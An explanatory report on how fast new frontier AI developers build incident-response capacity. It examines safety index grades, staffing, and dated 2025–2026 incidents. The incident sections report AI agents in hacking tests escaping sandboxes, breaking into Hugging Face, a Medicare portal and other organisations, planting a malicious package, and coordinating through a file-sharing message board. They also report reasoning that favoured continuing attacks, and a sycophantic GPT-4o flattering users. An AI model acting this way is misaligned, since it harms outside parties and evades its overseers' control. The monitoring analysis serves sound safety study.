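# How quickly newly founded frontier AI developers can build safety and incident-response capacity

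## What safety capacity consists of and how its growth can be timed

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Its safety capacity is the staff, procedures, tools and authority it uses to find, prevent and repair harm from those models. Until about 2021, only a handful of laboratories needed much safety capacity, chiefly OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Google DeepMind. More developers have joined them since, and several released a model publicly within a year of their founding. A well-funded newcomer can move that fast because chips are for sale and the basic training methods are public. It is much less clear how long such a company needs before it can test a model properly, review the model's output and respond when the model causes harm.

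| Developer | Founded | First public model | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (until 2025 Zhipu AI) | 2019 | GLM-130B, August 2022 | about 3 years |
| Anthropic | early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | about 2 years |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok, November 2023 | 8 months |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 | 4 months |
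| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | none in its first year | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | none of its own in its first year | – |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months |

Z.ai is older than the others but gained international attention in the same years. Meta Superintelligence Labs is a division of Meta, so it started with Meta's existing lawyers, reviewers and rules.

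### Incident response, content review and alignment staff

Safety capacity, broadly defined, includes everything from the locks on a server room to the powers of the board. Three functions determine how well a developer copes when a model in public use goes wrong, and a hypothetical case helps distinguish them. Suppose that on a Saturday night an engineer edits a chatbot's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Within an hour, the chatbot is giving people dangerous advice it refused to give the day before.

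Incident response means detecting such a failure, containing it, repairing it, informing those affected and changing the process that let it happen. The standard version in computer security, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the work into preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for cases in which an AI system escapes its operators' control, follows the same sequence. On an ordinary day, nearly all of the work is preparation. Someone is on call, someone watches the error reports, engineers keep the previous version of the model ready to serve, and everyone occasionally rehearses. On the Saturday night, the person on call has to confirm that the reports are real, judge how bad they are, wake someone with the authority to change a live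 product, and restore the old prompt. Over the following days, the developer tells users what happened and finds out why one engineer could make the change alone.

Eradication is the difficult phase of incident response for AI, because engineers can't delete a fault in a model's trained parameters the way they can delete a bad line in a system prompt. Until the developer has retrained the model, it has to return to an older one or put a filter in front of the faulty one.

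Content review means checking user requests and model outputs, with automated filters and human reviewers, and acting on violations. Filters score requests and answers in real time and block the worst. Human reviewers read a sample, go through complaints and borderline cases, suspend accounts and correct the filters' mistakes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) classes filters and usage monitoring as "deployment measures", which are safeguards against misuse of the model. During a failure, reviewers search the records to find how many people received the bad output, look for rewordings of the request that still produce it, and write a temporary rule to block it. A company without reviewers tends to learn of its failures from users and journalists.

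Alignment staff are the researchers and engineers whose main work is making models behave as intended and testing whether they do. They do most of this work before a release, while training the model and during pre-deployment testing, which checks for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. When something goes wrong, they reproduce the behaviour, trace it to the prompt, the training data or the reward used in training, and check that the fix has not broken something else.

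The functions also work at different speeds. Restoring an old prompt can take minutes and adding a new filter can take hours or days, while retraining a large model is more likely to take weeks. A developer with a good on-call rota and no alignment staff can therefore withdraw a bad model quickly but not know how to fix it. Without a rota, strong researchers who could fix the model may not learn about a weekend failure until Monday.

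### A yardstick for emergency response

Of the three, incident response has the most concrete public yardstick. It comes from the company survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a periodic grading of AI companies by outside experts. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked each company which of five elements it had in place:

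- a technical capability to roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past 12 months that included the models the company uses internally;
- a capability to tighten safeguards or switch off particular functions, such as web browsing, worldwide, with a successful test in the same period;
- at least one full live drill or simulation in the past 12 months;
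- a written emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold that triggers it, a named incident commander and a duty roster that runs 24 hours a day, seven days a week;
- a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at the relevant government agencies for each area of risk, for example biological or cyber.

The list is useful because it requires recent tests. Most companies that serve a model over the internet could in principle replace it with last month's version, but a test shows whether they can do so everywhere, including in their own staff's tools, within half a day. Setting the threshold and naming the commander in advance establishes who decides and on what grounds. None of this requires a large organisation, but it does set a minimum size. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one responder on shift at all times takes more than four full-time people, even before allowing for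 illness or holidays. A young company is more likely to have engineers on call overnight and accept slower reactions.

Rollback is only a partial remedy for newcomers such as DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which publish models with open weights that anyone may download, run and modify. They can roll back their own hosted services but not the copies on other people's machines. The list also omits two parts of incident response as defined above, informing the people affected and changing the process afterwards, and covers content review only through tightening safeguards. A company could meet all five conditions and still treat its users badly after a failure. The institute also did not test the answers. Z.ai ticked every box, while OpenAI and Anthropic replied in free text.

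In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness. These still need to be developed, with shared procedures suited to AI supply chains and to the different ways of deploying a model. So as of 2026, a new developer could borrow the general incident-response cycle from computer security but would have to write much of the AI-specific part itself.

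### The AI Safety Index and its grades

The survey is one input to a wider assessment, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since November 2024. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports, and added replies from the five companies that answered the 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains closest to their expertise and without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. A score of 4.0 corresponds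 to an A and 2.0 to a C.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | yes |
| OpenAI | C (C+ in the accompanying text) | 2.28 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | no |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | no |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | no |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | no |

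These grades measure what a company discloses as well as what it does. The Future of Life Institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, because companies control what outsiders learn, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Information sharing also directly makes up a sixth of the overall score. One of its ten indicators is whether the company completed the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is a policy position and little evidence of how well the company can respond to incidents.

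The five companies that answered rank in the top five. The others may have lost marks for not answering, or they may have chosen not to answer because they had little to report. Answering alone does not seem to raise a score much, since Z.ai, which answered, scored only a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

Age only partly explains the ranking. Anthropic is six years younger than OpenAI and scores higher. The three companies with failing grades were all founded in 2023, which is equally consistent with capacity taking more than three years to build and with their founders giving it less priority. A single round of grades cannot separate the two explanations, so the order in which each company did things matters more than its present rank.

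### Headcounts and the pool of specialists

If capacity depends on people, the obvious measure is the number of safety staff a developer employs, but no good figure exists. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together reportedly had 373 people in full-time safety work out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3 per cent. These numbers appear in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026).

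The laboratories had declined to give figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai counted generously, including people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and even bug bounty participants, who are outsiders paid for reporting flaws. But a search of public profiles will miss people who do not describe their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low and again gave no numbers of their own. Anthropic, with 119 people in the count, told the columnist that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

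Anthropic's objection to counting safety staff by job title is self-serving but has some merit. Such a count misses an engineer who builds the monitoring system for a whole product, though she may do more for safety than a researcher with "safety" in his title. But a company could use the same argument to describe almost anyone as safety staff, and nobody outside the company could check the claim.

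A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. By one rough count, about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety research in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. That count covered organisations with a recognisable safety research programme and put Anthropic at 40 people, a third of what Glass.ai found some months later. The difference comes more from definitions than from hiring. The Future of Life Institute used another definition in its survey, asking about teams that study subjects such as dangerous capabilities, the inner workings of models and the control of AI systems. It asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research and to count each person once, but only Z.ai gave a number.

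The figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the market for alignment staff is tight. If the pool of about 600 people grows by a fifth to a quarter a year, it gains 120 to 150 people. A new developer that wanted a research group of 40 would need to hire about a third of that year's entrants, unless it hired from competitors, which moves capacity between developers without adding any, or retrained its own machine-learning engineers, as many probably do. The count includes few Chinese groups, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many people DeepSeek or Z.ai can hire.

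The shortage should affect the other two functions less. Developers can hire incident responders from computer security and from the teams that keep large websites running, and content reviewers from social media companies or contractors that have done similar work for years. A newcomer can therefore plausibly blame the shortage for having too few alignment researchers, but it is harder to see an excuse for having no duty roster.

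### Dating the milestones

The dates of six events show how quickly a developer progresses: its founding, its first public model, its first dedicated safety staff, its first model card, its first safety framework and its first tested rollback. A model card, or system card, is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. A safety framework is a set of published rules on which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

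The time a company takes to build safety capacity can be counted from its founding, which shows how fast it builds, or from its first public model, which shows how long its users went without that capacity. The second figure is negative if the company had the capacity before it released anything. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026, so their intervals have no end date yet. DeepSeek's is at least two years and seven months, counted from its first model.

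Some of these events are easier to date than others. Releases, model cards and frameworks have public dates. The date of the first safety hire usually has to be inferred from a job advertisement, a personal profile or the company's own account, and a tested rollback may leave no public trace unless the company mentions it or has to use it. Safety staff can also leave. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, but the team was gone within a year, according to the column in Mint.

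The date a company publishes a safety framework is weak evidence of when it built safety capacity. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether they have broken a commitment. Seven scored zero on involving internal audit. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and the researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice.

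The mismatch between published frameworks and incident-response capacity can run either way. Z.ai claims a full emergency response capability but has no published framework. OpenAI has published frameworks and safety reports for years, but David Robinson, who led the writing of those reports, resigned in 2026, complaining that the company fixed problems only after they appeared. His examples included a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Robinson blames culture more than missing rules. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that people determined to game a rule will find a way, but he also wants better rules and laws. Both are critics arguing a case, and Robinson's is one former employee's account.

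Safety culture is nearly useless for timing the growth of safety capacity because it has no start date. It is easier to establish whether a control worked on a given day. A published plan shows that someone wrote it, and a survey answer adds only the company's claim that the plan is in use. A test attended by outsiders would be better evidence. The strongest evidence is a real failure in which users could see when the problem began and ended, although someone may already have been harmed by then.

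## How OpenAI and Anthropic handled their own incidents in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic received the two highest overall grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, so their handling of real failures is a fair standard for newer companies. Both have published dated accounts of incidents from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update within days. Both companies were much slower to notice that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

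### The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why testing did not stop the release. The update combined several changes, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version, which is unsurprising because it had been trained partly on user ratings. No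 pre-release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. Managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

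Users noticed the problem quickly, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI was also monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. It published its first explanation late on 29 April and the longer one on 2 May.

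OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight and announce small updates, since it had not announced this one in advance. There is some evidence that it followed through. In its 2026 reply to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that its standard launch evaluations now included new tests for emotional reliance, self-harm and mental health, which use simulated conversations.

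### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had not authorised the attack. The agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the attack peaked between then and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion, detected earlier that week, by an autonomous AI system then of unknown origin. The company had already closed the holes, replaced the affected credentials and told law enforcement. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026), OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert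 on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It connected them to the attack on 20 July and had told both Hugging Face and the public by the end of 21 July.

In its first statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). The later timeline suggests that this gave the team too much credit. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time of the alert, and had disclosed it publicly three days before.

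OpenAI had also missed several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a file-sharing service as a message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced the activity to agents but decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents used the file-sharing service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed its evaluations. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.

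OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the people leading the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They repaired the service as they would have after an ordinary computer fault, and the repair failed around the time the tests restarted. OpenAI had a monitoring tool, on-call staff and a procedure for security incidents, but the team that had seen the strange behaviour in May and the team that fixed the service in July did not share what they knew. The first unauthorised internet access was on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to the cause.

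Outside security specialists criticized this harshly. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams called OpenAI's failure to add monitoring after the first warnings "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI agrees that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response, though the signals are easier to interpret in hindsight.

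OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem. It began stopping the test runs on 19 July, and later deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Staff moved to security, safety and alignment work. On 26 August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

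OpenAI also now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during any training or evaluation that involves tools. Serious alerts page researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default is now to pause, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has also clarified who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

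OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident in detail. A page would also have achieved little if the responders had again let the test run.

Outside investigators checked only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, using about 1,300 agent transcripts. Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore did not cover the warnings in May and June or the tracing of the attack after 13 July. OpenAI is the only source for most of this, although Hugging Face's announcement independently confirms the date by which the victim knew of the attack.

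Hugging Face, which is not a frontier developer, took at most five days to detect the intrusion. It used language models to sort through security signals and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first would not process the attack data, so it ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Afterwards it upgraded its alerts so that serious ones would page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it was not fully prepared when the attack happened over a weekend.

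A second case, involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to assess. OpenAI's agents reportedly gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later and 15 days after OpenAI's main report on Hugging Face. If OpenAI found the access only while searching old records, most of the delay came from failing to detect it. If OpenAI knew in July, it failed to notify the government promptly, which would be worse because notification requires no new technology.

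### Anthropic's breaches during tests

OpenAI's breaches led Anthropic to discover its own. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs of its hacking tests for signs that its model, Claude, had reached the internet. It found some that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude had entered outside organisations' real systems. The evaluation partner's test environment had an open internet connection that neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about.

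Anthropic sent notices to the partner and the three organisations on Monday 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then it had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In the remaining incident described in most detail, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and the package ran on 15 systems in about an hour. The registry's own security systems removed it, without any involvement from Anthropic.

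Anthropic took a week to go from its first search to a public report, but it had not looked for about three months before that. Greg Casar, a US congressman who had asked the company for its records, wrote that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches (Casar, 2026). Two days before his letter, Anthropic had come close to conceding this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which said that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but in general ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished.

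The July search was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth breach from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and, by Anthropic's account, no others as severe.

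Anthropic changed its explanation as well. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. After testing how the models responded to changes in the evidence, Anthropic concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless. In July it had also praised its newest model for stopping once it recognised a real target, but when researchers reran that episode, the model usually carried on with the attack. Anthropic told the public within a week, but moving that quickly led it to get an important part of the story wrong in its own favour.

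### Pauses and the reassignment of engineers

Anthropic made its most striking use of its size before anyone there knew about the breaches. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The team feared that the company's newest models would attract well-resourced attackers and that its own use of agents had outgrown its controls. About 150 product engineers and some researchers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

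Few young companies could spare 150 engineers for several months, as Anthropic did. The company acknowledges that the effort still overlooked evaluations, especially those in environments run by outside partners. It had the staff and was willing to delay products, but it had not identified that part of the risk.

Human judgement was a bottleneck in training too. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn, faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspect environments, but people had to decide each case. Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Reviewers still wrongly dismissed some later warnings as false alarms.

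After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, paused internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. During the pauses it built an automated filter that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August both kinds of evaluation were running again, but some high-risk training remained on hold. Outside partners must now verify that a test environment is sealed before they begin, and monitor each run live.

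### How long each step took

The table counts the Hugging Face attack from the first code execution on that company's servers. "Unclear" means that the public accounts discussed above do not establish the date.

| | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's first three breaches | Anthropic's fourth breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 24 April 2025 | 11 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 | April 2026 (earliest) | January 2026 |
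| Detection by the developer | 27 April | 19 July, traced on 20 July | unclear | 23 July | August 2026 |
| Developer begins containment | 27 April | 19 July | unclear | 23 July | unclear |
| Notice to those affected | 29 April | by 21 July | 10 September | 27 July | unclear |
| First public account | 29 April | 21 July | unclear | 30 July | after 31 August |
| Onset to detection | 3 days | 8 days | at most 84 days | about 3 months | 6 to 8 months |
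| Detection to containment | same day | same day | unclear | same day | unclear |
| Detection to public account | 2 days | 2 days | unclear | 7 days | unclear |
| Onset to notice | 5 days | 10 days | 84 days | more than 12 weeks | more than 6 months |

Where the dates are known, both companies began containment on the day they recognised the problem, so nearly all the variation is in how long they took to recognise it. The same-day figures somewhat overstate how well they responded, because stopping a test does not undo a theft of data, and because Hugging Face had already ended the attack on its own systems. The eight days for Hugging Face would be more than seven weeks if counted from the late-May observation.

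### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

The institute's survey listed five elements of emergency response, including a tested 12-hour rollback and a round-the-clock duty roster. OpenAI and Anthropic ticked none of them and chose "other" instead. OpenAI wrote that it could roll models back worldwide and restrict their functions, and that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. Anthropic referred the institute to its safety framework, a compliance document and its transparency pages, without saying which elements it had in place.

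OpenAI's example of a successful rollback was the GPT-4o update. The rollback would not have met the institute's condition, because it took twice the permitted 12 hours and happened more than a year before the institute stopped collecting evidence. But OpenAI carried it out on a live service with hundreds of millions of users and published the timings, which is arguably better evidence than a ticked box for a faster rollback that nobody outside the company has seen. OpenAI did not mention a live drill or a 24-hour line to government agencies.

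OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute's survey that an automated monitor covered all its standard internal coding agents, reading their full reasoning and alerting staff to suspicious actions. The monitor did not cover the evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face some weeks later. OpenAI's answer may have been accurate, but it may still have given outsiders too much confidence, because the survey had no question about which activities were not monitored. Anthropic's answer gave outsiders even less to check. Casar later complained that the company had not fully answered his question about when staff must escalate an incident to its leadership, or report it to governments and those affected.

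### Slow detection or greater openness

The timings suggest that size and experience help a developer repair product faults quickly, but not detect incidents involving agents quickly. A different failure at Anthropic complicates this, because it involved an ordinary safeguard rather than an escaped agent and still lasted about eleven months. The company uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on conversations with contractors. There were 133 million such conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026.

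A better explanation is that detection is fast when people outside the company can see the fault and have a reason to complain. Millions of users saw the flattering version of GPT-4o within hours. Contractors had little reason to notice a missing filter, and nobody was watching most of the tests in which agents misbehaved. The victims of an intrusion can notice it, as Hugging Face did, but the first two organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed. OpenAI's quick response in April 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of internal capacity, since users did much of the detecting.

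OpenAI and Anthropic probably disclose more incidents than other companies do. Anthropic found its breaches by searching for them, and a company that keeps no transcripts or never reads them will have nothing to report. Axios reported that Meta, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, so the problem was not confined to the two companies.

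However, openness does not explain the delays. OpenAI missed warnings for weeks, and would have done so whether or not it later published a report. Some of the disclosure was also not voluntary. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own role, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's own tests. Both companies also withheld information. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, and Casar was still asking Anthropic for its logs in September.

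Newer developers can reasonably be expected to contain a problem on the day they learn of it, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. The months that passed before detection are a poor standard for any developer. If a newer company reports no breaches during its tests, that is weak evidence that none occurred unless the company has searched its records as Anthropic did. Even then, a search can miss breaches, as Anthropic's first search missed one.

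## Delaying the first release: Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

A new developer can gain time to build safety capacity by delaying the public release of its models. Anthropic held back its first chatbot for about half a year in 2022 and 2023. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025, sold a tool for adapting other developers' models nine months before it released a model of its own.

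### Anthropic before its first public model

Anthropic began with an experienced team. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in early 2021. Seven more OpenAI employees joined soon after, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Billy Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME. Amodei had helped show that models improve when developers train them with more data and computing power, and he had co-led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The founders therefore knew how to build large models and how to study their risks. Perrigo relied mainly on interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees but also quoted critics. TIME's owner runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic.

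Anthropic published research well before it had a product. Its papers of 2021 and 2022 covered training an assistant to be helpful and harmless, red teaming (paying people to provoke harmful answers) and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some of this work directly prepared the company to run a chatbot, since people who have spent months attacking a model know what its filters will have to catch. But it gave Anthropic no practice in handling complaints or withdrawing a faulty version outside working hours.

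In the summer of 2022, Anthropic, then about 50 people, finished training Claude. Amodei thought it was far more powerful than any chatbot he had seen. He decided not to release it, and his staff kept testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

Amodei's stated reasons for the delay had more to do with competitors than with whether his own staff were ready. On a podcast in February 2026, he said he had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes him explaining that once another company had launched, the race had begun and Anthropic could release its own model. By this account, Anthropic stopped waiting because OpenAI had launched, not because Claude had passed a safety test. Anthropic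 did gain several months of extra testing, but as a by-product of its decision to avoid starting a race.

Growth in staff is hard to match to these dates. Anthropic had about 50 people in summer 2022 and about 500 in mid-2024. Amodei has said that it grew from about 300 to 950 in less than a year, up to November 2024, so the 300 would have been around the start of that year. Contrary Research, an investor's research site that reports his remark, also gives a total of 1,097 for 2025 and a growth rate that implies about 190 people in 2022. That is nearly four times Perrigo's figure of 50 for that summer, and hiring late in the year may not explain all of the difference. None of these figures counts safety staff separately, and none dates from the public release in March 2023. Anthropic probably had more than 50 people by then, but it was still small compared with its competitors.

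### What allowed Anthropic to wait, and what it cost

Sympathetic investors helped Anthropic delay its first release. Some of its earliest money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative methods and whose members took catastrophic risks from AI seriously early on. Sam Bankman-Fried, later jailed for fraud, invested $500 million through his firm FTX. Anthropic was also a public benefit corporation, so its board could legally weigh a social mission against investors' returns. Because it had no public product yet, it had no existing customers to disappoint by waiting.

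Delaying a release also cost less in 2022 than it would now. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, released in March 2024, had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected models trained later that year to cost about $1 billion and the next generation about $10 billion. A company that holds back a model it spent billions on has to explain to its investors why the model is earning nothing.

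Perrigo judged that the decision to withhold Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei has acknowledged a clear business cost, which NDTV summarised as the loss of a market lead. Nobody can check the estimate, because the launch never took place, and a company of 50 people might have struggled to handle anything like ChatGPT's demand. The benefit is equally uncertain. Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months", and in 2024 he called the choice probably right but "not totally clear-cut". People who follow the companies have speculated that OpenAI heard about Claude before ChatGPT came out, in which case withholding it may not have slowed anyone.

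### The Responsible Scaling Policy and its pause pledge

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, about two and a half years after its founding. Although Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude, the public release still came six months before the policy.

The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards Anthropic would need at each. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the central commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to update the policy regularly. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, was a little softer than later descriptions.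 It said the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety procedures fall behind.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's policy with similar ones, and GovAI credits these frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic had imposed the rules on itself and could change them. In 2024 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told Perrigo that such a process could easily give way to the profit motive.

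The pause pledge lasted until version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) stressed what it had kept and added. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews, with an appendix on commitments related to competitors. More outside review makes it easier to check the company's claims, but it doesn't replace an advance promise to stop.

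According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Many also now expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Anthropic's conduct later that year only partly fits that expectation. It moved product engineers to security work in the spring and paused some tests and training after discovering its breaches, so it was evidently still able to stop. But it chose those pauses itself, and the last of them came only after the harm had come to light, whereas the old pledge was meant to bind it beforehand.

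Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026. The policy's thresholds apparently still matter enough for the company to warn investors about them. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quoted Anthropic's revised share prospectus as saying that the company "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

### Safe Superintelligence and the straight shot

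Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned a "straight shot" to a safe superintelligence, without first selling weaker products as other developers do.

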